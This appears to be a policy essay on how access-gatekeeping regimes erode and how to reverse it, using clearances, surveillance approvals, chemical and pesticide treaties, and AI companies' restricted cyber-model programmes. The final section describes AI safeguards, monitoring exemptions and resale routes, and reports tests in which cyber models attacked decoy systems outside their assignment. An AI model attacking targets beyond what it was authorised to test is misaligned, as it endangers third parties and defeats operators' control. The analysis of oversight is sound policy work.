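The repeated-file test also cannot detect drift. An old file showing an income of $210,000 passes a $200,000 threshold every year, however much prices rise, so the test would have shown no change in the accredited-investor definition for decades. To detect drift, the gatekeeper has to compare the threshold with prices, and what the capability lets users do now with what it let them do when the rule began. If the wording changes, staff should decide the files under both versions, to separate the effect of the new text from any change in how they interpret the criterion.

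### Who should hold the figures

Officials who handle applications have to enter the data, but they should not be the only people who calculate the results, because the results may reflect badly on them. A separate office, such as an inspector general's, should have access to the individual records and choose the audit samples.

Someone also has to check the data. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 statistics that ODNI used to oversee seven agencies and found 63 per cent inaccurate or incomplete. Agencies enter the number of people with a clearance twice on ODNI's form, and five of the seven entered two different numbers. ODNI had told agencies to name a senior official responsible for the data, but it never defined the job and did not know who these officials were. The statistics were quarterly figures for 2024, so the errors do not show that the earlier annual totals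 were wrong.

GAO also found that ODNI used the data to assess progress only on how long clearances take. A calculation error between 2020 and 2024 made even that process look faster than it was. If superiors judge a gatekeeper only on speed, its staff have a reason to approve doubtful cases quickly.

The annual surveillance statistics that Walton criticised came from the government, which makes the applications. Since a 2015 law, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts has also had to publish how many applications the court granted, modified or denied, according to its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The office counts proposed applications, while the Department of Justice still reports final ones and includes the courts' figures alongside its own.

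### What to publish

A gatekeeper can safely publish totals, approval rates, the share of exceptions and the audit result with its margin of error. It can also announce that it rechecks people at random, since this deters cheating without revealing whom it will pick. Each figure needs a definition, and if the definition changes, the gatekeeper should publish the figure under both definitions for at least a year. When ODNI changed its method, it also restated the 2010 total. Readers could therefore see that clearances had grown by about 3 per cent in the following year, as the Federation of American Scientists noted. A comparison with the original total would have suggested 14 per cent.

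Some details would help a dishonest applicant. Reasons for refusal should appear in broad groups, such as "identity" or "purpose", without revealing which flaw exposed a forged document. The old files used in the repeated-file test should stay secret because they would show applicants exactly where the borderline lies. Approval rates for individual offices are useful to overseers, but they also show applicants which offices to try first.

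Withholding too much makes erosion harder to see. ODNI stopped naming agencies in its figures for 2016 and no longer separated government employees from contractors, which prevented outsiders from analysing the data in more depth, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Government Security Clearances Continue to Drop, Backlogs Remain*. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* lists denial rates for "Agency #1" to "Agency #10", so readers cannot tell which agencies' rates have changed since 2014, when the figures named them. In August 2022, the latest total ODNI had released was still the one for 2019, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022). If a gatekeeper has to hide the names of its offices, it can give each one a permanent code, so that outsiders can follow each office's record without knowing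 where to apply.

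## Limiting and reversing erosion

If the repeated-file test shows that staff have become more lenient, the gatekeeper can tell them to return to the old standard, but people already admitted under the looser reading will still have access. A gatekeeper can guard against erosion by capping the number of permissions, making them expire or having an outsider approve each use. Once erosion has happened, it can recheck users, withdraw access or end the old terms that earlier users kept.

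### Why reversal is harder than prevention

A refused applicant loses an opportunity, but a user who loses access may also lose what they spent expecting it to last. Suppose a testing firm spends $400,000 on staff and equipment after a gatekeeper admits it. If the gatekeeper withdraws access three years later, much of that money is wasted, so the firm has good reason to pay for lawyers and lobbyists to fight the decision.

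Wrongly admitted firms also become harder to remove as they accumulate. A gatekeeper that wrongly admits 50 firms a year can prevent next year's errors by refusing 50 applicants, who are probably not organized. To correct ten years of errors, it has to remove 500 firms, which may by then have a trade association. Lawmakers in this position often bar new entrants and let existing ones stay, as Congress did with the hospitals that kept their status.

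Existing users may have legal claims too. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a federal agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it starts to withdraw the licence, unless the holder broke the rules wilfully or public safety demands faster action. Under the same Act, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the licence stays valid until the agency decides, so a slow decision can extend it indefinitely past its expiry date.

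European law offers similar protection. In *Tre Traktörer v. Sweden* (1989), a company had lost its licence to serve alcohol in its restaurant. The European Court of Human Rights treated the economic interests tied to the licence as a possession but accepted that Sweden could withdraw the licence. Sweden still lost on another point, because the company could not challenge the decision in court. Such claims may not prevent a justified withdrawal, but they make it slower and more expensive. They also shift the burden of proof to the gatekeeper, which usually has to show why an existing user should lose access, whereas an applicant has to show that it qualifies.

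Some access is impossible to reverse. An agency can stop an official from requesting more phone records, but it cannot make the official forget the ones they have read.

### A cap on the total

A cap limits how much of a capability all users together may have, however many the gatekeeper admits. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets one for the most dangerous chemicals, including sarin, VX and mustard gas. A government may keep these chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection against chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks. Each country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne a year. Russia, by comparison, declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons after it joined.

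The treaty allows each country one small main production site, and other approved laboratories may each make at most 10 kilograms a year. To support the cap, governments must declare these sites, report each year what they made and plan to make, and admit international inspectors. Both countries normally have to give 30 days' notice before one transfers any of the chemicals to the other.

A government that loosens its criterion for laboratories can admit more of them, but they must all share the same one-tonne cap. Existing users therefore have a reason to object to newcomers whose eligibility is doubtful and who could leave them with less. A cap gives an organised group an interest in resisting erosion, which the general public usually lacks. But the same group may also try to keep out deserving newcomers.

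The cap does not control who gets the chemicals. Ten laboratories with 100 kilograms each offer more opportunities for theft than one laboratory with a tonne, and a tonne of nerve agent could still kill many people. Some research laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year do not have to declare their production. Declarations can also be incomplete. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes after joining in 2013, but inspectors later found repeated gaps in its account. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

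It is also hard to tell how well the one-tonne limit would hold up under pressure, because most governments probably have no lawful use for that much. A cap is tested more when thousands of businesses want more than it allows.

### Two exemptions for one chemical

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills pests in soil, timber and stored food. It also damages the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, required industrialised countries to phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. The treaty allows two main exemptions for pesticide use, which work very differently.

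One is for critical uses, mostly in farming. A government has to nominate each use and show that growers have no technically and economically feasible alternative, that they are limiting emissions, that existing stocks are insufficient and that someone is working on substitutes. A technical committee examines the nomination and can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing. The member governments then approve a fixed number of tonnes for a particular year, and the permission expires when that year ends.

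The other exemption covers quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which stops pests from travelling with traded goods such as logs and grain. Governments have to report how much they use, but the treaty doesn't limit the amount, set an expiry date or require them to justify the use.

The table gives the tonnes of critical use that governments approved and the tonnes of quarantine and pre-shipment use that they reported. The critical-use figures to 2024 come from *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). They include developing countries from 2015. The 2025 critical-use exemption and the quarantine figures from 2010 onward come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026).

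| Year | Critical use approved | Quarantine and pre-shipment use |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | About 10,000 |
| 2006 | 13,418 | About 10,000 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | About 10,000 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | About 10,000 |
| 2009 | 5,255 | About 10,000 |
| 2010 | 3,867 | 10,956 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 9,700 |
| 2012 | 1,261 | 8,854 |
| 2013 | 611 | 9,824 |
| 2014 | 484 | 11,122 |
| 2015 | 745 | 8,174 |
| 2016 | 658 | 8,351 |
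| 2017 | 290 | 9,899 |
| 2018 | 245 | 10,684 |
| 2019 | 117 | 8,993 |
| 2020 | 89 | 9,540 |
| 2021 | 70 | 10,573 |
| 2022 | 44 | 7,867 |
| 2023 | 53 | 7,973 |
| 2024 | 4 | 8,003 |
| 2025 | 3 | Reports incomplete |

The estimate for 2005 to 2009 is rough, because the Ozone Secretariat (2019) put quarantine use at more than 10,000 tonnes a year for the previous twenty years, but its yearly figures since 2010 are often lower. Even so, between 2010 and 2024 approved critical use fell by 99.9 per cent, while quarantine use fell by only 27 per cent.

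**Early lobbying.** In 2004, industrialised countries won large critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide by arguing that they had no economically viable substitute, Down To Earth (2004) reported. The United States received 9,553 tonnes for 2005, about 60 per cent of the total. Its tomato growers were allotted 2,865 tonnes and its strawberry growers 1,834, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide for 2005*. Pesticide Action Network complained in *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004) that American consumption could rise to 37 per cent of its 1991 level in 2005, the year it was supposed to end. The treaty's limit for the previous two years had been 30 per cent.

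The early limits were clearly loose. TEAP's *Critical Use Nominations* (2004) has a section on the benefit of the doubt the panel gave governments in the first round, so the experts seem to have been lenient. For 2005, governments requested 18,704 tonnes and approved 86 per cent of it, but the countries that reported their use consumed only about 11,500 tonnes for critical purposes that year. American companies also held nearly 13,000 tonnes in stock at the end of 2004, although a shortage of stocks was one of the conditions for an exemption. Some of that gas may have been reserved for other customers.

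The European Commission allowed its member states only 2,777 of the 4,393 tonnes that the treaty's members had approved for 2005. According to its *Commission Decision*, it allowed less because alternatives had spread since the member states drew up their requests.

Every exemption expired, so the lobbying had to succeed again each year. The committee took the most recent exemption as its starting point, and under the rules governments were to avoid any increase except in unforeseen circumstances. By 2014 industrialised countries were requesting only 484 tonnes, and they received all of it, so most of the decline came from smaller requests rather than the committee's cuts. Governments may have requested less because they expected the committee to refuse more, or because growers had found substitutes. The United States received its last exemption for 2016. The only exemption left for 2025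 was 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery in Canada, which has committed not to apply for 2026, according to an Ozone Secretariat record of the decision.

This system takes a lot of work. The committee had to assess all of the more than 140 nominations that governments submitted for 2005. Growers also had to plan their crops without knowing how much gas they would have in later years.

### Were substitutes simply easier to find?

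The obvious explanation for the contrast is that one exemption had limits and expiry dates and the other had neither. But farmers may also have found substitutes more easily than exporters did. A farmer whose substitute works less well loses part of a crop, whereas a quarantine treatment that misses a few beetles can let a pest into a new country. Exporters must also use a treatment that the importing country accepts. India, for example, requires logs from Uruguay to be fumigated with methyl bromide before shipping, according to TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026).

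Fumigating nursery soil before planting is the best test of these explanations because it falls under different exemptions in different countries. Only the United States classes this treatment of nursery crops as quarantine use. Elsewhere it counted as a controlled use, and governments phased it out through the critical-use process. American nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes of methyl bromide under the quarantine exemption in 2009. TEAP thinks the amount has since fallen but has no accurate figures.

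The comparison with other countries suggests that the choice of exemption mattered, because a lack of substitutes alone should have caused their nurseries the same difficulty. The comparison is imperfect, since soils, pests and local pesticide rules vary. The American classification may also be a case of stretching, since other governments evidently read "quarantine" more narrowly.

New Zealand's experience supports the same conclusion. Its reported quarantine use of methyl bromide fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 27 tonnes in 2024, after it tightened the limit on the gas in the air from 5 to 1 part per million. Exporters began to capture the gas after fumigation, which doubled the cost of using it and made it worthwhile to strip bark from logs instead. They also treated logs with another gas, phosphine, in ships' holds on the way to China. These substitutes already existed or needed only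 modest changes, but exporters had more reason to adopt them once methyl bromide became expensive. Part of the reduction came from moving treatment abroad, because some logs are now treated with methyl bromide on arrival in India.

The European Union went further and stopped using methyl bromide for quarantine in 2010. It still trades in timber and food, so the chemical is not indispensable, but the replacements have drawbacks. One of them, sulfuryl fluoride, is a very powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2024 the EU banned it for treating wood because of health concerns and a lack of evidence that it worked.

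The rival explanation is therefore partly right. The need for foreign approval probably would have made quarantine use fall more slowly under any rules. But the rules also affect whether substitutes are available, because governments that wanted critical-use exemptions had to show that someone was looking for alternatives, which the quarantine exemption did not require. The evidence suggests that the stricter exemption was a major cause of the difference, but it does not show how much the limit, the expiry date and the technical review each contributed, since critical users faced all three.

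The official figures may also make the critical-use system look more effective than it was. Some farmers could have used old stocks after their exemptions ended, and TEAP believes that around 1,000 tonnes of unreported stock may remain. Gas used for one purpose can also be reported under another. Sri Lanka appeared to have exceeded its limit for 2024 until it corrected its report and confirmed that the gas was for quarantine. That was probably an honest mistake, as it had reported similar quarantine use for years. Still, users have a reason to relabel what they do when one exemption is strict and a similar one is unlimited, so a gatekeeper that caps one category needs to monitor related categories too.

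### Re-verification

Expiry makes users ask for access again, whereas re-verification lets them keep it unless they fail a recheck. Re-verification is still needed after a good first check, because people change jobs, firms change owners and laboratories close.

Frequent basic checks can work better than rare thorough ones. Suppose 4 per cent of qualified users stop qualifying each year. If the gatekeeper rechecks each user every ten years and catches everyone who no longer qualifies, about 18 per cent of users will be unqualified at any given time. If the gatekeeper rechecks every two years but catches only half of the unqualified users, the figure is about 11 per cent. Catching all of them every two years reduces it to about 4 per cent.

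Rechecking users more often takes more work. With 2,000 users, a ten-year cycle means 200 rechecks a year and a two-year cycle means 1,000. A gatekeeper can reduce this work by checking basic facts often, such as whether a professional licence is still valid, and reserving full checks for a random sample and for users who report a major change. Rechecks also burden users, who have to keep producing evidence and may worry about losing their livelihood through a clerical error.

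Rechecks, like audits, fail to catch stretched criteria if the people doing them interpret the criteria just as loosely. Someone who had no part in the original decision should therefore recheck at least some users.

### Independent authorisation of each use

Some regimes let an admitted organisation decide when to use the capability, while others require an outsider to approve each use. Britain moved from the first model to the second for communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

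The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 gave the police, the customs and tax authorities and the intelligence agencies access to data, and let ministers add other public bodies by order. In 2002 the government proposed adding every local council and many departments and agencies, but withdrew the plan after protests. A later order, in force from January 2004, added councils and many regulators, but limited the kinds of data they could obtain and their reasons for obtaining it. A senior official within each body approved its requests.

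**Complaints about councils.** Newspapers and campaigners accused councils of using the Act's powers for trivial matters. The best-known case involved covert surveillance, a different power in the same Act. In 2008, officials from Poole council in southern England followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. A tribunal later ruled the surveillance unlawful. Parliament responded with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, and from November of that year councils needed a magistrate's approval for covert surveillance and for communications data.

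After the 2012 reform, the police and most other bodies could still approve their own requests for communications data. Public authorities approved 514,608 notices and authorisations for this data in 2013, according to the Interception of Communications Commissioner, who then oversaw the system. Councils account for less than 1 per cent of authorisations, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* from IPCO, the office that now oversees these powers. The reform therefore added an independent check for councils, which had drawn the loudest complaints, but did not change how most requests were approved.

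**The 2016 Act.** In 2015, ministers removed about a dozen bodies from the list of those that could request data. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 then wrote the remaining list, nearly 50 entries plus councils, into statute and specified for each body which officials could approve requests and for what purposes. But the Act also gave many of these bodies, though not councils, access to a new kind of data, records of the internet services a person's device had connected to.

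The bigger change followed a December 2016 ruling by the European Court of Justice in a case brought by British politicians. The court ruled that access to stored communications data should require prior approval from a court or independent body, except in urgent cases, and that only serious crime could justify access in criminal investigations. The government amended the Act in 2018 and set up the Office for Communications Data Authorisations, which took its first decision on April 26, 2019. The Office replaced both internal approval by the police and the magistrates' checks on councils. It did not initially decide urgent requests or those from the intelligence agencies, though agency requests made only for serious crime now need independent approval too.

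Most bodies can no longer approve their own routine requests, and the most revealing data are available only for more serious offences. The number of bodies had also fallen, but in 2020 ministers added five, including the Environment Agency, which had access under the 2000 Act. An amending Act of 2024 also lets some regulators use their general legal powers to obtain communications data outside criminal investigations, without going through the independent office.

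Applications also rose by 31.5 per cent between 2020 and 2024, or about 7 per cent a year, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). The rise alone doesn't show erosion, because more crimes now leave traces on phones. There is no good long-term comparison either, because authorities counted requests in different ways under the old system, and the Interception of Communications Commissioner (2015) warned against ranking authorities by their totals.

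It is also unclear how much stricter the new office is than the officials it replaced. Refusal rates alone would be a poor measure, as they were for the American surveillance court. IPCO reported that in 2017, when the police still approved their own requests, specialist staff returned 33 per cent of applications for more work and refused 0.83 per cent. The approving officials returned another 5 per cent and refused 1.71 per cent. To compare the two systems fairly, someone would have to give both the same old applications.

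Independent authorisation takes money and time. The authorising office had around 100 staff in 2023 and worked from 7am to 10pm every day, according to IPCO's *OCDA assesses one million applications* (2023). It merged with the oversight body the following year. The combined organisation authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants in 2024, and its budget for 2025–26 is £15.31 million. That is roughly £50 per authorisation, even counting its inspections and other work. The police also spend time preparing requests, and investigations have to wait for answers.

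A queue encourages people to look for shortcuts. IPCO found that authorities were marking a growing number of requests as "Priority 2", a grade meant only for urgent operational needs. If reviewers cannot keep up with these Priority 2 requests, they may have to examine each one less carefully or delay routine requests.

Reviewers' independence also depends on their funding and access to information. The Home Secretary, who is responsible for policing, sets their budget, and reduced it by about 4 per cent for 2025–26. The commissioner warned that further cuts could mean fewer or less thorough inspections and slower decisions. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to show the commissioner certain documents, and released them only in September 2024, after the commissioner objected. A law that requires independent approval should therefore guarantee the reviewer's funding and access to records.

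Independent authorisation is most useful against stretching, because the person who interprets the rule no longer benefits from interpreting it generously. California reviews medical exemptions for a similar reason. But a reviewer who applies the law cannot stop Parliament from adding bodies to the list or creating a way around the review.

### Withdrawal and an end to grandfathering

Withdrawal takes access away from a user who broke the rules or no longer qualifies. It is the most direct response to evasion, and it stops a known false admission from becoming an accepted way to get in. The gatekeeper needs clear legal power to withdraw access, evidence that will survive an appeal, and a way to make the user stop, since cancelling a permit does little if the user still has the equipment.

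Officials may hesitate to withdraw access because the user will complain and may go out of business. A temporary suspension is easier to justify when the danger is serious but the facts are uncertain, provided that an independent person reviews it quickly. The gatekeeper can also set penalties in advance, such as a warning for late paperwork and immediate suspension for lending access to someone else. Users then know what to expect, and officials have less discretion to excuse the ones they like.

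Unused access is the easiest to withdraw, because the holder has little stake in keeping it. A regime could end any permission that has gone unused for two years and let the holder reapply under the current criterion. Some users would make a token request to keep their access, so the gatekeeper should check why they used it, not just whether they did.

Grandfathering can last for decades unless someone decides to end it for the whole group. If 4 per cent of the exempted users leave each year, the group takes about 17 years to halve. By then, newcomers will have spent years competing with rivals who never had to meet the same standard.

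The fairest way to end access under old terms is to announce a date far enough ahead for users to qualify under the new ones or recover what they spent. Because the danger continues until then, the gatekeeper can require the cheapest safeguards at once and the expensive ones only at the deadline.

If waiting is too dangerous, the government can pay people to give up what they have. After a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, Scotland, in 1996, Britain banned almost all private handguns, including those already lawfully owned. Owners surrendered more than 160,000 guns, and the government paid them roughly £90 million in compensation. Payment is easier to defend for people who followed the rules than for those who lied to qualify. It also shifts the cost from users to taxpayers, who may reasonably ask why officials approved so many people.

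Much of that expense is avoidable if each permission states from the start that the criteria may change and that users will have to meet the new ones. This weakens later claims that users relied on permanent access, and it lets them decide how much to invest with that in mind. The gatekeeper still has to enforce the condition, because users who see it waived for ten years will have good reason to think it won't be enforced.

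The right remedy depends on how the admitted group widened, and many regimes will need more than one.

| Remedy | Widening it answers best | What it does not fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the total | Growth in overall access, whether from drift, new routes or too many exceptions | Who gets a share | Refuses deserving applicants once the total is full |
| Expiry unless renewed | Drift, and exceptions that outlast their reasons | Stretching, if the same lenient staff decide renewals | Repeated applications and uncertainty for users |
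| Re-verification | Users who no longer qualify, and evasion that the first check missed | A loosened reading that the recheck also applies | More checks and more intrusion |
| Independent authorisation of each use | Stretching by officials who benefit from a generous reading | New bodies or bypasses that lawmakers add | Delay, staff and a protected budget |
| Withdrawal | Evasion and known false admissions | A criterion that is itself too loose | Appeals, and serious harm when the gatekeeper is wrong |
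| End to grandfathering | Past rewriting, stretching or drift that survives after the rule is tightened | Future erosion | Transition periods or compensation |

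## Applying the steps to restricted AI cyber models

OpenAI and Anthropic have had to write criteria, check applicants, grant exceptions and revise their rules within a single year. Both companies limit how much their models help the general public with hacking. They train the models to refuse some requests and run classifiers, automated filters that block suspicious requests. Approved users meet fewer blocks, and some of them can also use models trained specifically for security work.

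### How the programmes grew

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot that started on February 5, 2026. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and a small number of researchers and teams could ask for more permissive models by invitation. In April, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also gave the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refuses less security work. In May it offered a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders of critical infrastructure.

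In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers of Daybreak, its range of security products. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red also gives access to models trained to find and exploit software flaws.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often two models completed a set of requests about advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5 per cent with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0 per cent. A false admission to Red therefore gives an attacker far more help with such requests than a false admission to Blue, which gives fairly little.

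On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers and rated the model's cyber capability "Critical", the top level in OpenAI's safety framework. The company opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers the same day, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

In early April, Anthropic chose about 50 organisations for Project Glasswing and gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software. It added about 150 more in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Its original Cyber Verification Program also relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. On October 6, Anthropic merged the two into one programme with three tiers, all of which include the newer Mythos 5.1, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security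 teams*.

### Who may apply for which tier

The table below combines OpenAI's terms from late November with Anthropic's from October and the account in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

| Tier | Who may apply | What it opens | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Defensive work with fewer refusals | The newest general models keep their standard safeguards |
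| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development and GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations that protect their own systems, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | Incident investigation, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities | Most simulated attacks |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks | Deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems |
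| Anthropic: Specialized Access | A limited group of organisations | Tests of systems such as power grids and flight operations, with the fewest blocks | Anything outside the organisation's authority to test |

These criteria combine an applicant's function with its stated purpose, so they adapt to new kinds of work but can also be stretched. OpenAI, for example, considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which almost any security company could claim.

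Anthropic's reasons for refusal are more specific. It considers whether the applicant's main business is defence, whether a third party could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A refused firm could at least dispute some of these points.

Anthropic also promises to place each applicant in the highest tier that the applicant's information supports. This saves a firm from applying twice, but it may give the firm more access than its work requires. The Defense Department similarly gave security clearances to many people who never needed to see classified information. Anthropic could instead choose the lowest tier that covers the work the applicant describes.

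OpenAI is more careful about defaults. Blue approval does not include Red, and an administrator has to switch on reduced refusals for particular users or projects. This means someone in each organisation has to decide who needs reduced refusals, though OpenAI relies on that person's judgement.

### What the companies check

Suppose the twelve-person firm that tests hospital networks applies to both programmes. At OpenAI, it fills in a form and then completes a business verification run by Persona, an identity-checking company. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that OpenAI then does its own eligibility and suitability checks. For Red, the firm must also have its staff log in through a central company account. If it wants GPT-6 Cyber, its automated requests must by default come from internet addresses it has registered in advance.

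Anthropic's checks also get stricter at higher tiers. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that Defense Access requires an identity check and a subscription. Red Team Access adds business verification, phishing-resistant login, and controlled credentials.

Most of these checks establish who the applicant is or protect its account from thieves. A hardware security key keeps strangers out of an honest tester's account, but a dishonest tester can buy one too. Evidence of the applicant's purpose comes mainly from its description of its work and from proof such as accreditations, client references and past reports. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has accepted self-attestation for some security controls. In May it let organisations attest that their logins resisted phishing, as its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains.

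Neither programme's main terms mention routinely checking that each target's owner has agreed to the test. Both companies forbid unauthorised testing, but an accredited firm could still use the model against a hospital that never hired it. The logs might not reveal this, because an authorised attack on a hospital network uses much the same commands as an unauthorised one. A company could sample tests after the fact, ask for the contracts and confirm a few of them with the clients.

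The conditions for GPT-6 Cyber come closer to checking purpose. According to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, organisations must pass a review of their intended uses and security practices. Individual researchers can join only by invitation, after checks on their identity and professional suitability. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* adds that OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. This could catch a model that exceeds its assignment, but is less useful if the user lies about the assignment.

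### Monitoring, and who is exempt from it

AI companies have an advantage over the regulators of machine guns or radioactive material, because a company that hosts its model can watch how people use it. Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. By default, human reviewers examine the activity that its automated systems flag.

Organisations that already had permission to use Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models without data retention can use the new programme on the same terms. Banks and hospitals can have good reason to want this, since attackers could use a record of their unfixed security flaws. Anthropic plans to replace this exemption with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that will let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control.

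Amazon's Bedrock platform does not yet support human review of flagged activity, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to customers who already have an exemption from data retention. This restriction is consistent with the rules, but it means that the only customers who can use the programme on Bedrock are those who would be subject to less oversight on any platform.

The exemption ends when Enterprise Frontier Safeguards becomes available. In October, Anthropic expected to launch the system later in the autumn. If the launch slips, the exemption continues without anyone deciding to renew it, so a fixed expiry date would be safer.

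Approval for Daybreak doesn't exempt a customer from data retention, because OpenAI treats that exemption as a separate permission. A customer with both generally has to set up another system, Private Safety Processing, before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

In April OpenAI warned that it might limit permissive models where it could not see how people used them, particularly on other companies' platforms. Four months later it offered both Daybreak tiers through Amazon (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). Customers there still need OpenAI's approval, but approval does not show OpenAI how they use the models. The expansion is justified if OpenAI can now monitor use on Amazon's platform about as well as on its own. Otherwise, OpenAI put commercial convenience ahead of a risk it had itself identified.

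### Serving customers

An admitted security company may want to use the model for its own clients, whom neither AI company has checked. If it could resell access freely, one approval might open the model to thousands of unknown users.

OpenAI bans resale under ordinary Daybreak access and runs a separate partner programme for companies that want to serve customers. OpenAI's partner page lists 20 companies, including Cisco, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike. Partners can build approved capabilities into a product with limited functions, or have their own trained staff operate the model and give customers the results.

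Anthropic has opened only the second of these routes, the managed service, in which the approved company's staff run the model and the client receives a finished report or repaired code. The company must apply separately for each service, accept six security commitments and have a named officer sign the application. Anthropic is not yet reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves, but companies can register interest.

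Starting with managed services is sensible because a trained person stands between the client and the model. But that person works for a partner company that the client pays, much like the factory-paid auditors in Gujarat. A client that asks for a test of a network it doesn't own may be one the partner doesn't want to lose. Anthropic or OpenAI should therefore recheck a sample of these jobs rather than leave the partner to judge its own clients.

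### Existing members and the US government

Anthropic did not ask existing members to reapply in October. It moved former Glasswing partners straight into Specialized Access, and they do not need reapproval for Anthropic's current models. Members of the older verification programme keep access, under the old terms and security requirements, to the models they already have, and Anthropic moves them to the relevant tier for newer models.

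This is grandfathering, and there is a fair case for it. Anthropic had reviewed the Glasswing partners within the previous six months and had made the June group meet its security requirements before giving them access. Reviewing them all again would have interrupted their search for flaws in widely used software.

But Glasswing and Specialized Access have different criteria. Anthropic chose Glasswing partners because an attack on their code could be catastrophic. Specialized Access is for organisations with authority to test dangerous systems such as power grids. A company that maintains an important software library meets the first criterion but not necessarily the second. Since Anthropic has limited the transfer to current models, it could check each partner against the Specialized Access criterion when it releases the next model.

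The US government helps review every new applicant for Specialized Access. Officials may know things about an applicant's foreign connections that Anthropic cannot find out. Anthropic's terms do not specify who makes the final decision, or whether officials apply the unpublished trusted-partner framework made under Executive Order 14409. A refused applicant may therefore not know whether to complain to Anthropic or to the government.

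### Which expansions pass the test?

Both companies have made other changes alongside their wider programmes, but some of the expansions are much easier to justify than others.

OpenAI's growth in April seems to have come from admitting more people rather than loosening the criterion, at least for ordinary trusted access. Individuals had been able to qualify through an identity check since February, and many more of them could pass it. OpenAI first offered the more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In May it tied further expansion to better verification and monitoring, which gave outsiders a standard to hold it to.

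Of OpenAI's expansions, the August one was the least consistent with that standard, because it gave access before some of the safeguards were in place. OpenAI did not require individuals to use hardware security keys until September 1, three weeks after it introduced the new tiers, and it gave existing users until October. It promised better monitoring "in the coming weeks". It "strongly" encouraged customers to use a review mode that checks a model's riskier actions before they happen, but did not require it. OpenAI openly described the extra risk and argued that faster defence was worth it, but it did not estimate the size of the risk or the benefit.

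OpenAI has since tightened one part of the criterion. In August it offered both Blue and Red to approved individuals. By November individuals could no longer apply for Red, although some had access by exception. The published terms do not give the number of exceptions, so readers cannot tell whether they are rare.

The case for widening access to GPT-6 Cyber has stronger support. OpenAI started with a small group, required separate approval and added monitoring for cyber tasks. It also tested whether the model would attack decoy systems outside its assignment. Without explicit safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked the decoys in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber, Atom Heart Magazine reports. These are OpenAI's own tests, and they concern accidents more than deliberate misuse. On November 5, OpenAI announced that it would extend the model to all approved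 Red customers in the coming weeks, but customers still needed separate approval at the end of November. If OpenAI drops that requirement, it should explain what has replaced it.

A smaller change in late November also passes. OpenAI had reserved reduced refusals on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, for Red customers, and said it was working on extending them to Blue. It then extended them only to Blue users whose organisations had already passed the stricter review for Red approval.

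Anthropic gave a clear purpose when it announced its June expansion, and estimated that for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It said it was not releasing the model to everyone because nobody had yet developed strong enough safeguards. That is a reasoned case for admitting about 150 organisations, but Anthropic did not estimate the added risk that one of them would misuse or lose control of the model.

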